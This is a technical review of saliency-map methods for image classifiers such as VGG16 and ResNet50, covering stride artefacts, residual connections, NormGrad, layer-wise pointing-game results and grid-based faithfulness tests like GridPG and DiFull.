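A convolution with a stride of 2 creates unequal gradients in a different way. A kernel three cells wide that moves two cells at a time reads the cell at the centre of each window once, and the cells between two centres twice. In two dimensions, the counts multiply, giving a pattern that repeats every two cells:

| Cell in each 2×2 group | Times read by a 3×3 kernel | Times read by a 1×1 kernel |
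|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 |

If every weight and every output gradient is 1, these counts are also the gradients of the input cells. Real weights make the pattern less regular, but it repeats at the same positions in every channel.

A 1×1 convolution with stride 2 is the extreme case, because it skips three of every four cells. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that ResNet50 and ResNet34 contain such convolutions, and that the skipped cells receive no gradient from them.

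### Where ResNet50 puts its strides

The grid affects a map more in some versions of ResNet50 than in others, because implementations place the stride differently. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes the original design, and *ResNeSt* (2020) describes several later changes.

| Version | Stride on the main path | Stride on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
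| Original ResNet50 | first 1×1 convolution | 1×1 convolution |
| Many later versions, including PyTorch's | 3×3 convolution | 1×1 convolution |
| ResNet-D | 3×3 convolution | 2×2 average pooling, then a 1×1 convolution without stride |
| ResNeSt | 3×3 average pooling | 2×2 average pooling, then a 1×1 convolution without stride |

In the original version of ResNet50, the main path and the shortcut skip the same cells, so three quarters of the cells in the outputs of block1, block2 and block3 can't affect the class score. A LayerCAM map at one of these outputs is correctly zero in those cells. Grad-CAM can still highlight them because it uses a single weight per channel. A speckled map can therefore be more faithful than a smooth one, at least in this version.

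In PyTorch's version, the 3×3 convolution reads every cell, but it reads some only once. The shortcut also reads those cells, which partly makes up for the imbalance.

### Grid patterns in ResNet50 maps

In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Wagner, Köhler and colleagues describe a grid in their maps of ResNet50. Their method searches for a small set of pixels whose removal changes the predicted class. The grid was clearest on the object but faintly visible outside it. They compared ResNet50 with VGG16, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, and describe a grid only for ResNet50.

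Nie and colleagues had noticed similar patterns in gradient-based maps and suspected that the shortcuts caused them. Wagner and colleagues did not commit to a cause. Strides are at least as plausible a cause as shortcuts, and the two explanations overlap because the shortcuts at the start of block2, block3 and block4 usually have a stride of 2. A gradient passed back from block4 through shortcuts alone would reach only 49 of the 3136 cells in block1's output, one for each cell of the final grid.

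The spacing of the grid could help settle this, because the strides at the start of block2, block3 and block4 would create patterns that repeat every 8, 16 and 32 pixels of the image.

### Comparing single layers in VGG16 and ResNet50

In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) compared maps from single layers of both networks. She computed each map by multiplying each activation by its own gradient, summing over the channels and taking the absolute value. She then removed pixels from the image, starting with the least salient, until the network's prediction changed, and scored a map higher if more pixels could be removed before that happened.

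She then repeated the test with maps from other images. These maps contain no information about the image being tested, so their scores depend mainly on texture. Finely speckled maps score worse because they disrupt the image more.

In VGG16, the borrowed maps did about equally well whichever layer they came from, and allowed Grabska-Barwińska to remove roughly 10% of the image's signal. In ResNet50, their scores changed in steps that matched the grid sizes, and were lowest for the layer just before each strided convolution. The exception was the first layer, the only one followed by max-pooling. She concluded that strides without pooling create fine-grained artefacts, and recommended max-pooling for networks whose decisions people need to interpret.

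This recommendation seems to conflict with Han and colleagues, who attribute scattered maps to max-pooling. The likely explanation is that max-pooling selects a different cell in each channel, while a stride favours the same cells in all of them. If 512 channels each selected one of four cells at random, about 128 would select each cell, and the sum over channels would be fairly even. A 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2 would send all 512 gradients to the same cell. But channels that respond to the same feature often peak in the same cell, so some scatter from max-pooling remains after summing.

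Grabska-Barwińska also tested whether ResNet50's bias terms, the constants that its layers add to their outputs, were the cause. She gradually removed them while retraining the network, which kept more than 99% of its performance. Removing them improved maps that distinguish positive from negative evidence, but hardly affected the absolute-value maps. She names the shortcuts and layer sizes as possible causes that still need testing.

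In VGG16, averaging the maps from all layers except the input worked best, whereas in ResNet50, averaging only the last two did. She suspects that the artefacts in ResNet50's earlier layers cancel out any benefit from their finer grids.

### Removing the stride pattern

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, tested this more directly by changing how ResNets downsample. They left the network's first strided convolution as it was and tried three ways of changing the others:

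- **Replacement:** two ordinary 3×3 convolutions with a smooth reduction in grid size between them, trained to reproduce the output of the original strided convolution.
- **Averaged gradients:** the network's predictions stay the same, but each strided convolution passes back the average of four copies of its gradient, shifted by zero or one cell in each direction. This turns the pattern 1, 2, 2, 4 into 2.25 everywhere.
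- **Averaged outputs:** the network runs each strided convolution on four shifted copies of its input and averages the results, which also changes its predictions.

Noise is measured by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring cells. The insertion and deletion results in the table are averages over three ResNets and their hidden layers. They use DeepLift, which compares an image's activations with those for a blank image.

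| Change | ResNet50 accuracy | Total variation of ResNet50's gradient maps | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.15% | (baseline) | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Replacement | 76.05% | −8.2% | +2.1% | +11.8% |
| Averaged gradients | 76.15% | −13.2% | +0.8% | +16.2% |
| Averaged outputs | 73.00% | −16.3% | −7.0% | +44.2% |

All three changes made the maps smoother, which confirms that strides add noise. But total variation fell by only 8% to 16% in ResNet50, so most of the differences between neighbouring cells have other causes.

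Smoothing also made the deletion scores worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network depends on some cells more than others because of its strides. If so, removing the grid hides a real property of the network. Their suggestion seems right, and in the original ResNet50 it follows directly from the skipped cells.

Their results also support using earlier layers. For ResNet50, the best DeepLift map by insertion came from block3 of the network with replaced convolutions and scored 0.706, against 0.684 for Grad-CAM at the last layer. The best by deletion came from block1 of the unchanged network and scored 0.044, against 0.147 for Grad-CAM. These layers were chosen after all layers had been tested, so the scores show early layers at their best.

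### Residual connections carry the gradient back

A residual block computes y = x + f(x). To avoid confusion with the block's output y, write s for the class score. By the chain rule,

∂s/∂x = ∂s/∂y + Jᵀ ∂s/∂y

where J holds the derivatives of f. The first term is the gradient at the block's output, unchanged, and the second is the part that travels back through the block's convolutions. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) expresses the same idea by adding the identity matrix to the block's own derivatives.

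Here is an example with four positions in one channel:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the output | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Part from the convolutions | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Gradient at the input | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The gradient at the input still peaks at positions 1 and 3. Without the shortcut, the input would receive only the gradient in the middle row, which peaks at position 4. If f(x) is small, the activations are also similar before and after the block, so both the gradients and the activations used in a layerwise map change little.

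The standard ResNet50 limits this result because it applies a ReLU after the addition, which blocks the gradient wherever the output is zero. This alone changes Grad-CAM's weights at the input of the last block. The gradient at that block's output is the same at all 49 positions of a channel, but the shortcut passes it back only where the channel is active.

The other limitation is that only 12 of the 16 residual blocks have a plain shortcut. The first block of each stage changes the number of channels, so its shortcut contains a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the gradients of different channels. In the stages block2, block3 and block4, the first block also shrinks the grid.

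### Do maps change less within a stage?

The formula doesn't guarantee that maps within a stage look alike, because f could be large. But ResNets seem to tolerate changes to single blocks. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) reports that removing one layer from a trained ResNet barely affects its performance, while removing one from VGG greatly reduces it.

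Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2020) use this finding in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation* to decide which layers to explain. They write two consecutive blocks as

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

so that a signal can pass through both blocks, either one or neither. It can't bypass a downsampling step, though, and they note that removing one does serious damage. They therefore take one map from the end of each stage.

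The argument for using one map per stage has also been applied to VGG16, by writing each layer as its input plus a remainder. This is always possible when the input and output have the same size, but the remainder need not be small, and the damage from removing a VGG layer suggests that it isn't. The argument is therefore weaker for VGG16.

Published layer-by-layer comparisons broadly fit the prediction for ResNets. In Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison, the Grad-CAM map stopped highlighting the animal when the chosen layer moved from one stage to another, but not when it moved within the last stage. Muzellec and colleagues found that fine variation in ResNet50V2's gradients was stable within each stage and jumped between stages, whereas in VGG16 it also changed within stages.

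However, shortcuts may not be the reason, because layers in the same stage also share a grid size. The entropy of AlexNet's maps changes little between pooling layers, even though AlexNet has no shortcuts. The jumps between stages don't show the effect of shortcuts alone either, because the grid shrinks at the same point.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reports that randomising the weights of one convolution inside a residual block in the last stage of ResNet-34 left the saliency map largely unchanged. The paper attributes this to the shortcut, which carries activations and gradients around the randomised layer. It argues that a faithful map should keep the shortcut's contribution, so a map that changes little in such a test isn't necessarily ignoring what the network learned.

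No experiment found so far removes the shortcuts from ResNet50 and compares the saliency maps with and without them. The closest is *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (2020), which compares ResNet34 with a version without shortcuts. But it studies which image patches individual units respond to, not which parts of an image support a class. A proper test would have to train the version without shortcuts separately, and might also need to match the two networks' accuracy.

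## Pointing tests at each depth

The best depth for a saliency map depends on the method used to compute it. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) compared nine methods at different depths of VGG16 and ResNet50 using the pointing game. This test checks whether a map's highest point falls on the right object. Grad-CAM did best at the last stage of both networks. But on the full set of photographs, five of the nine methods did best at an earlier stage in ResNet50, and three did in VGG16.

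### NormGrad

One of the nine methods, NormGrad, was their own. It is based on the gradients that determine how each weight changes during training. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so the gradient of a weight is a sum over positions. NormGrad uses the terms of this sum before they are added up.

Take a 1×1 convolution. Write x_c(u) for input channel c at position u, and g_k(u) for the gradient at output channel k. If L is the training loss, the weight w_kc that connects the two channels has the gradient

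∂L/∂w_kc = Σᵤ g_k(u) · x_c(u)

Position u therefore contributes one product for every pair of channels. To reduce these products to a single number, NormGrad squares them, adds them up and takes the square root. This gives

m(u) = ‖g(u)‖ · ‖x(u)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A position scores highly if the layer is very active there and the loss is sensitive to that activity. For a 3×3 convolution, x(u) contains all the values in the 3×3 patch around u.

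The table compares NormGrad with two related methods at three positions, each with activations of 3 and 4 on two channels. The gradients are those of the class score. Linear approximation multiplies each activation by its gradient and adds the products across channels. Selective NormGrad drops the negative products before taking the norm.

| | Position A | Position B | Position C |
|---|---|---|---|
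| Gradients | 2, 0 | −2, 0 | 4, −3 |
| NormGrad | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Linear approximation | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| Selective NormGrad | 6 | 0 | 12 |

NormGrad gives A and B the same score, although A supports the class and B counts against it. Selective NormGrad corrects this and closely resembles LayerCAM. No activation is negative after a ReLU, so both methods keep the same products there, but LayerCAM sums them and selective NormGrad takes the square root of the sum of their squares.

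To use NormGrad anywhere in a network, such as after a ReLU, Rebuffi and colleagues imagine a 1×1 convolution at that point which copies every channel unchanged. This "virtual identity" has no effect on the network, but its weights would still have a gradient, which splits by position in the same way. With it, the activations and gradients also come from the same place, as they do in Grad-CAM.

To check the trick, they compared its maps with those from real convolutions on 50,000 ImageNet images. They report an average correlation above 95% at every layer tested, though their detailed figures give 94.3% for VGG16's last convolution. Pointing accuracy changed by about half a point on average, so the trick should have little effect on a comparison of depths.

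### The best layer for each method

The main test used the 4952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007 and their difficult subset. Always pointing at the centre scores about 70% on the full set and about 42% on the difficult subset. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent at its best layer. For VGG16, a label such as "stage 5" means the ReLU after the last convolution of that stage.

| Method | ResNet50, all | ResNet50, difficult | VGG16, all | VGG16, difficult |
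|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 (block4) | 82.3 (block4) | 86.6 (stage 5) | 74.0 (stage 5) |
| Linear approximation | 90.2 (block4) | 81.9 (block4) | 86.4 (stage 5) | 74.5 (stage 5) |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4 (block4) | 77.0 (block4) | 86.0 (stage 5) | 72.6 (stage 5) |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 90.7 (block3) | 82.2 (block4) | 82.1 (stage 5) | 67.0 (stage 5) |
| Excitation backprop | 84.5 (block4) | 71.5 (block4) | 77.5 (stage 5) | 57.8 (stage 5) |
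| NormGrad | 84.6 (block3) | 72.2 (block3) | 81.9 (stage 4) | 64.8 (stage 4) |
| Gradient, largest channel | 83.9 (block2) | 70.3 (block2) | 86.6 (stage 5) | 66.4 (stage 4) |
| Gradient, sum of channels | 80.0 (block2) | 62.9 (block2) | 76.8 (stage 2) | 57.9 (stage 2) |
| Guided Backpropagation | 82.3 (block3) | 67.9 (block3) | 75.8 (input) | 53.0 (input) |

Excitation backprop is Zhang and colleagues' method, and the contrastive version is the one with the subtracted map.

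Rebuffi and colleagues write that "in no case" was the earliest layer the best, but their table lists the input as the best layer for Guided Backpropagation in VGG16. This is the only exception among the nine methods, and it is minor because Guided Backpropagation had the lowest VGG16 scores of all.

The scores at every depth are shown only for ResNet50, as a graph. At most of the layers, Grad-CAM did worse than always pointing at the centre of the image.

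For some methods, the arithmetic alone rules out the last layer of ResNet50. The gradient there is the same at every position, so a map made only from gradients is flat and has no highest point. NormGrad's map there is the length of the activation vector times a constant, so after rescaling it is identical for every class. This probably explains why NormGrad did better at block3, where the gradients can vary with position and class. In an earlier paper, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2019), in *NormGrad*, derived how the two methods are related at ResNet50's last layer:

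Grad-CAM(u) = max(cos θ, 0) · NormGrad(u)

Here θ is the angle between the gradient and the activations at u. Its cosine is negative where the activations count against the class. Grad-CAM removes those positions, while NormGrad keeps them.

In VGG16, the gradient still varies at the last convolution, where the largest-channel gradient method tied with Grad-CAM at 86.6% on the full set. On the difficult subset, it trailed Grad-CAM by 7.6 points, even at its best layer. Good results on ordinary photographs are therefore weak evidence that a map distinguishes classes.

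VGG16's last stage also had no clear advantage with a different kind of method. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) makes maps from small changes to an image that alter the network's answer, while limiting how much they alter the activations of chosen layers. In its pointing test, the ends of stages 4 and 5 tied for best, and the stage 4 results were less sensitive to how much the maps were blurred. When the images were resized first, stage 5 alone was best. The comparison is loose because the layer here constrains the change to the image and doesn't set the map's grid.

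### Two measures of what a layer knows about classes

To decide how much each layer should count in a combined map, Rebuffi and colleagues measured how well its features separate the classes, in two ways:

- **Feature spread** is how much a layer's activations differ between images. They average the activations over the grid for each image, then take the mean distance from the average over all images.
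- **Classification accuracy** is the share of images that a simple linear classifier gets right when trained on the layer's activations.

Feature spread and classification accuracy generally rise with depth, but in VGG16's last two layers the spread falls while accuracy keeps rising. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the fall to the scale of the activations. If two images have average activations of 20 and 40 at one layer and 2 and 4 at the next, the spread falls from 10 to 1, but the images are just as easy to tell apart.

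This explanation is certainly possible for VGG16. If we multiply the weights and biases of its 12th convolution by ten and divide the weights of the 13th by ten, the feature spread at the 12th rises tenfold, but the network's predictions stay exactly the same. The linear approximation and NormGrad maps at that layer also stay the same, because the gradients shrink by the same factor as the activations grow.

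Combining maps from different layers also tests whether the last two layers of VGG16 are worse at separating classes. If they were, giving them less weight should help, or at least do little harm. The table shows the change in pointing accuracy, in percentage points, from the best single layer to a combination of layers. All maps use linear approximation, and each combination multiplies them together after raising each to the power of its weight.

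| Weights | ResNet50, all | ResNet50, difficult | VGG16, all | VGG16, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | +0.87 | +1.84 | +0.42 | +2.91 |
| Feature spread | +1.01 | +1.78 | −2.92 | −6.80 |
| Rising evenly with depth | +0.52 | +0.72 | +0.49 | +2.87 |
| Equal | +0.32 | +0.83 | −0.25 | +0.52 |

Weighting by spread works well in ResNet50 but does much worse than equal weights in VGG16. The same is true with selective NormGrad, and when the maps are added instead of multiplied. The late layers of VGG16 are clearly useful despite their low spread, which supports the scale explanation. But Rebuffi and colleagues don't report how large the activations are at each layer. Dividing each layer's spread by its average activation would show directly whether scale accounts for the fall in spread.

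In VGG16, weights that simply rise with depth do almost as well as weights based on measured accuracy. The benefit may therefore come mostly from favouring late layers while still using some detail from early ones.

Combining layers doesn't help every method. Only linear approximation and selective NormGrad improved in all four tests, by 0.5 to 2.9 points with the best weights. Grad-CAM's best combination in VGG16 was 6 points worse than its last layer alone. The gains are a little inflated because they come from the best of several weightings, chosen using the test photographs.

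Rebuffi and colleagues also use the rise in class information to help explain why Grad-CAM fails at early layers, where activations respond to cats and dogs alike and averaged gradients can't correct for that. Lee and colleagues' results with better channel weights suggest that this is only part of the explanation.

Both measures also describe a layer's features rather than the class sensitivity of its maps. Rebuffi and colleagues measured class sensitivity directly by comparing VGG16's maps for the most and least likely classes on 1000 ImageNet photographs. For excitation backprop and Guided Backpropagation, the two maps had a correlation close to 1 at every layer, so using a deeper layer did not make these methods sensitive to class. Contrastive excitation backprop had the correlation closest to zero. Linear approximation and Grad-CAM had negative correlations, so places that supported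 one class tended to count against the other.

### VGG16 and ResNet18 in 2026

*Hidden Monotonicity*, from January 2026, compares layers in VGG16 and in ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50. It rewrites a trained network as the difference between two networks that have no negative weights, using the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

Here a is the total input that raises a unit's activation, and b is the total that lowers it. If a is 3 and b is 5, an ordinary ReLU outputs 0. The split version stores 5 and 5. Their difference is also 0, but the stored values preserve information about how strong the inputs were. SplitCAM applies a formula like LayerCAM's to these split activations and their gradients.

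The tests used 50 photographs for choosing layers and 566 for the final scores, all from 50 ImageNet classes. The table gives results for VGG16. "Score inside object" is the share of the map's total score that falls within the object's outline. Pixel flipping removes the most salient pixels first, up to 20% of the image, and a higher value means the class score fell faster.

| Method | VGG16 convolution | Pointing game | Score inside object | Pixel flipping |
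|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM | 6th (56×56) | 91.2% | 65.1% | 1.79 |
| SplitCAM | 7th (56×56) | 83.6% | 56.3% | 2.40 |
| SplitCAM | 12th (14×14) | 93.8% | 63.5% | 1.59 |
| LayerCAM | 2nd (224×224) | 85.5% | 58.0% | 2.19 |
| LayerCAM | 7th (56×56) | 79.8% | 57.6% | 2.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 3rd (112×112) | 88.7% | 61.4% | 2.09 |
| Random map | (none) | 45.8% | 42.5% | 1.59 |

SplitCAM scored highest in the pointing tests at the 12th convolution, but LayerCAM did better at the 2nd than at the 7th. SplitCAM's score also fell 7.6 points from the 6th convolution to the 7th. Grid size can't explain this drop, because both layers have the same grid and used the same settings. One possible reason is scatter from max-pooling, since the 7th convolution comes just before a pooling layer and the 6th doesn't.

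Methods score best on pixel flipping at different layers than on the pointing game. The *Hidden Monotonicity* supplement reports that almost every method scored best on pixel flipping at the 7th convolution, while maps from later layers changed less when the image changed slightly. But pixel flipping seems to give better scores to maps that highlight scattered pixels. A map that exactly marked the object scored 1.05, which is worse than random, and the layer where SplitCAM did best on the pointing game scored the same as random. Pixel flipping is therefore poor evidence that the 7th convolution shows what the network uses.

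In ResNet18, later layers pointed better for all five of these methods:

| Method | Earlier ResNet18 layer | Later ResNet18 layer |
|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM | 74.7% (block1) | 97.2% (block4) |
| LayerCAM | 86.5% (block2) | 97.1% (block4) |
| Grad-CAM | 67.8% (block2) | 94.5% (block4) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 85.2% (first convolution) | 96.5% (block4) |
| Guided Backpropagation | 86.7% (first convolution) | 93.8% (block3) |

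The appendix has a longer version of this table with "ResNet50" in its caption, but its heading is "ResNet18" and its scores match the main ResNet18 table. The study has no ResNet50 results. Its highest VGG16 pointing score is 95.6%, from a gradient-only method called SplitGrad at the 12th convolution. The paper doesn't name the network beside that score, but the *Hidden Monotonicity* slides identify it as VGG16.

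The study doesn't measure entropy either. It describes mid-layer SplitCAM as balancing interpretability and "focus (low entropy)", but only when commenting on example pictures. Its layer rankings therefore don't measure how concentrated the maps are.

The LayerCAM results for VGG16 are hard to reconcile with those of Rebuffi and colleagues. As printed in *Hidden Monotonicity*, the LayerCAM formula keeps negative gradients, which makes it the same as linear approximation with negative totals set to zero. Setting those totals to zero can't move the highest point of a map that has any positive values, so the two methods should point to the same place. Yet linear approximation did best at VGG16's last stage, while LayerCAM's best layer for localisation in the *Hidden Monotonicity* search was the 2nd convolution.

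Differences between the tests may account for the difference in results. Rebuffi and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object, which helps coarse maps, while *Hidden Monotonicity* counted only points inside the outline. Its photographs also come from ImageNet, where one object usually dominates. That would explain why Guided Backpropagation, which has low class sensitivity, beat LayerCAM there but came last in VGG16 on PASCAL VOC. With only 50 photographs for choosing layers, a single image changes the pointing score by two percentage points.

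The search also selected the first convolution for Grad-CAM in VGG16, where Grad-CAM scored only 63.8%. In the other VGG16 sweeps, Grad-CAM produced its best maps at the end of the network, so this result probably comes from a fault in the comparison.

### Is deeper better?

With Grad-CAM, later layers nearly always score higher on pointing tests. With other methods, this depends on the formula, and in ResNet50 the last layer can be useless for a gradient-only map even if it has learned a lot about the classes. On PASCAL VOC, the last stage still gave the best single-layer result in three of the four tests. In the fourth, block3 beat block4 by only 0.4 points, using a different method. The combined maps scored higher still, so early layers hold useful detail even though they seldom give the best map alone.

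## Grid tests and the problem of matching layers across networks

If the map for "boat" highlights the water, a pointing test on an ordinary photograph can't show whether the map is wrong or the network really relies on water. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, reduced this uncertainty by joining four photographs into one test image. They also compared methods at the same layer of the same network, where several that usually look very different performed about equally well. Comparing two networks is harder because VGG16 and ResNet50 have no layers that correspond exactly, and the rule for pairing layers can affect which network's maps look more focused.

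Rao and colleagues tested VGG11 and ResNet18 in their 2022 paper. The extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), adds VGG19, ResNet152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet. Neither paper tests VGG16 or ResNet50. The closest tested networks are VGG19, which has one more convolution than VGG16 in each of the last three stages, and ResNet152, which has the same feature-map grids and type of residual block as ResNet50 but 50 blocks instead of 16.

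### Three tests on grids of photographs

The simplest test is the Grid Pointing Game, or GridPG. It has four steps:

1. Choose photographs that the network classifies correctly with at least 99% confidence.
2. Join four of them, all from different classes, into a 2×2 grid of 448×448 pixels.
3. Compute the saliency map for one of the four classes.
4. Divide the positive score inside that class's photograph by the positive score in the whole grid.

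If the four photographs receive positive scores of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and the first is the target, the result is 6/10 = 0.6. A perfect map scores 1, and a map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25. Background inside the target photograph counts as correct, so if a network recognises boats by the water, the map is not penalised for highlighting the water. Favouring the centre of the grid doesn't raise the score, because all four photographs share the centre equally.

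A low GridPG score doesn't prove that a map is wrong. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the network may detect real evidence for one breed in the photograph of the other, and a faithful map would show it.

DiFull ("fully disconnected") removes this possibility. Each photograph passes through the convolutions separately and has its own copy of the classifier, which receives no input from the other three. Any saliency outside the target photograph is therefore certainly an error, which no test on natural images can establish. Rao and colleagues also put the same class in the top left and bottom right corners, to catch methods that highlight both zebras, for example, when only one affects the class score.

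Grad-CAM makes exactly this error. Suppose a channel responds to stripes, and we explain the "zebra" score of the top left classifier:

| | Top left (zebra) | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right (zebra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM applies the average gradient, 0.25, to both zebras, so it scores only 0.5. LayerCAM keeps the zero gradient at the bottom right and scores 1.

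DiPart ("partially disconnected") is a more natural version of DiFull. The whole grid passes through the convolutions together, but each classifier uses only the feature-map positions that correspond to its own photograph. Other photographs can affect it only where receptive fields cross the border. Scores on DiPart were close to those on DiFull, so little evidence seems to cross the border.

A faithful map must have a high DiFull score, but a high score alone is weak evidence that a map is faithful. A map that covers the right photograph evenly scores 1, and any method that multiplies by the gradient at each position passes almost automatically, because the gradient is zero outside that photograph.

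### Results at the input, middle and final layers

Most of these methods were designed for one depth. To apply them at other depths, Rao and colleagues cut the network in two, treat the first part as preprocessing, and explain the second part as if the activations at the cut were its input. They made 2000 maps per method for each test.

Input × gradient is another name for linear approximation. Integrated gradients is similar, but averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.

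Rao and colleagues publish the individual scores as box plots rather than numbers, so the table describes the GridPG results in words. The score expected by chance is 0.25.

| Method | Input | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | median below chance | poor | good |
| Input × gradient, integrated gradients | near chance | poor | good, similar to Grad-CAM |
| Plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation | near chance | (not described) | at chance in ResNets, noisy in VGG |
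| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time) | weakest | better | best |
| RISE (covers random parts) | poor | poor | poor |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | high | high | high |

Grad-CAM is unlikely to work well at the input, where the only channels are red, green and blue, because no weighting of those three can pick out a dog. Its maps there highlight edges in all four photographs. Medians below 0.25 may be partly due to a scoring rule that counts a map with no positive values as 0.

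The 2023 version also plots the average GridPG score against the fraction of the network's depth, from 0 at the input to 1 at the last convolution. Integrated gradients and input × gradient improve steadily with depth in all seven networks. Grad-CAM scores poorly until close to the last convolution, and so does Ablation-CAM, which weights each channel by how much the class score falls when that channel is removed. Relevance propagation scores well throughout.

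*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the comparison at the input and the final layer with a stricter score. A pixel counts only if it is guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, to stay among the highest-scoring K% under any sufficiently small change to the image. The study used five networks, including VGG11 and Wide ResNet-50-2, a version of ResNet50 with wider layers. In ResNet18, Grad-CAM and its relatives were again worse than chance at the input, while Grad-CAM at the final layer was nearly perfect when K was 10%.

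The two studies disagree about RISE, which was among the best methods for Anani and colleagues, probably because of the scoring. RISE averages random masks, weighted by the class score each one produces, so every pixel gets a positive value. If the four photographs receive 5, 4, 4 and 4, the GridPG score is 5/17, or 0.29, even though the map ranks the right photograph first. Keeping only the top quarter of the pixels would raise the score to 1. GridPG therefore tests concentration as well as localisation, and a map with a high, even background scores badly.

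### How much of the difference disappears

Grad-CAM looks far better than input × gradient or integrated gradients in the usual comparison, which applies Grad-CAM at the final layer and the other two at the input. Rao and colleagues found that the three localise about equally well when all are applied at the final layer. They conclude that the gap between methods "narrows considerably", but they don't give a single figure for it.

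In ResNets, Grad-CAM, input × gradient and integrated gradients agree at the output of the last residual block because they compute essentially the same map. Averaging the gradient across positions does not change it there, so input × gradient gives the same weighted sum as Grad-CAM. GridPG ignores negative values, so Grad-CAM's final ReLU makes no difference to the score, apart from small effects of enlarging the map. The class score is a linear function of these activations, so integrated gradients is identical to input × gradient if the baseline is zero.

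In VGG networks the methods differ at the last convolution, so their similar scores are more informative. But GridPG changes how a VGG network classifies. The network's fully connected layers take a 7×7 grid as input, so on the larger test image they slide across 64 positions, and the class score combines the results. Only four of these positions cover a single photograph. Combining overlapping positions evens out the gradients, which may make Grad-CAM and input × gradient more similar than they would be on an ordinary photograph.

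Some differences remain at the final layer. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation still localise poorly, and RISE and the other relatives of Grad-CAM do so on about half the grids when applied to VGG19.

### What smoothing changes

Much of the weakness of pixel-level maps comes from positive and negative scores lying side by side. Rao and colleagues blurred the maps with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its surroundings. Here is a simplified example with two photographs of four pixels each, in which blurring replaces every pixel with the average for its photograph:

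| | Target photograph | Other photograph | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before blurring | 5, −2, 4, −1 | 4, −5, 3, −2 | 9/16 = 0.56 |
| After blurring | 1.5 everywhere | 0 everywhere | 1 |

Before blurring, the score counts the positive 4 and 3 in the wrong photograph and ignores the negative values that cancel them.

When blurred with a kernel 257 pixels wide, integrated gradients at the input of VGG11 and VGG19 scored higher than Grad-CAM at the final layer, even though it explains the whole network. The two methods also began to succeed and fail on the same grids. The next table gives the rank correlation between the GridPG scores of blurred integrated gradients at the input and Grad-CAM at the final layer. The ResNet18 and VGG11 figures come from the supplement to the 2022 paper by Rao and colleagues.

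| Network | No blurring | 33 pixels | 129 pixels | 257 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| ResNet18 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

All four correlations peak with a 129-pixel kernel, whose standard deviation is about 32 pixels, the width of one cell in a ResNet's last grid. The input map therefore agrees best with the late map when the two are about equally coarse.

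Blurring helped input × gradient much less in ResNets than in VGG networks. The correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.44 in VGG19 but only from 0.10 to 0.18 in ResNet152. Rao and colleagues traced the difference to batch normalisation rather than the shortcuts. Batch normalisation rescales and centres the values between layers, and when they repeated the test on VGG networks that use it, blurring no longer gave a systematic improvement.

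Their explanation depends on the bias terms. In a ReLU network without biases, the input × gradient values of all the pixels add up exactly to the class score, so averaging them over a small region estimates what that region contributed. Batch normalisation moves much of the evidence into biases, which aren't attributed to any pixel. This agrees with Grabska-Barwińska's finding that removing the biases from ResNet50 improved its signed maps. Blurring would probably help VGG16 more, because the standard VGG16, unlike ResNet50, has no batch normalisation.

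### Why relevance propagation scores well at every depth

The version of relevance propagation that Rao and colleagues mainly used passes back only positive contributions through nearly all the convolutions. The pattern of positive and negative scores at the last layer therefore largely persists back to the input, and the early maps get their localisation from the late one. The method's flat curve thus does not show that early layers themselves locate the object as well as late ones do.

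When they let more negative contributions through, localisation became poor, especially at the input. *Playing the Network Backward*, a 2026 paper on the theory of such methods, points out that the positive-only rule is the same as excitation backprop, and also derives the more general rules that keep both signs. Excitation backprop gave almost identical maps for the most and least likely classes when Rebuffi and colleagues tested it on VGG16. The version in the grid tests keeps negative contributions in the fully connected layers, which probably explains its class sensitivity.

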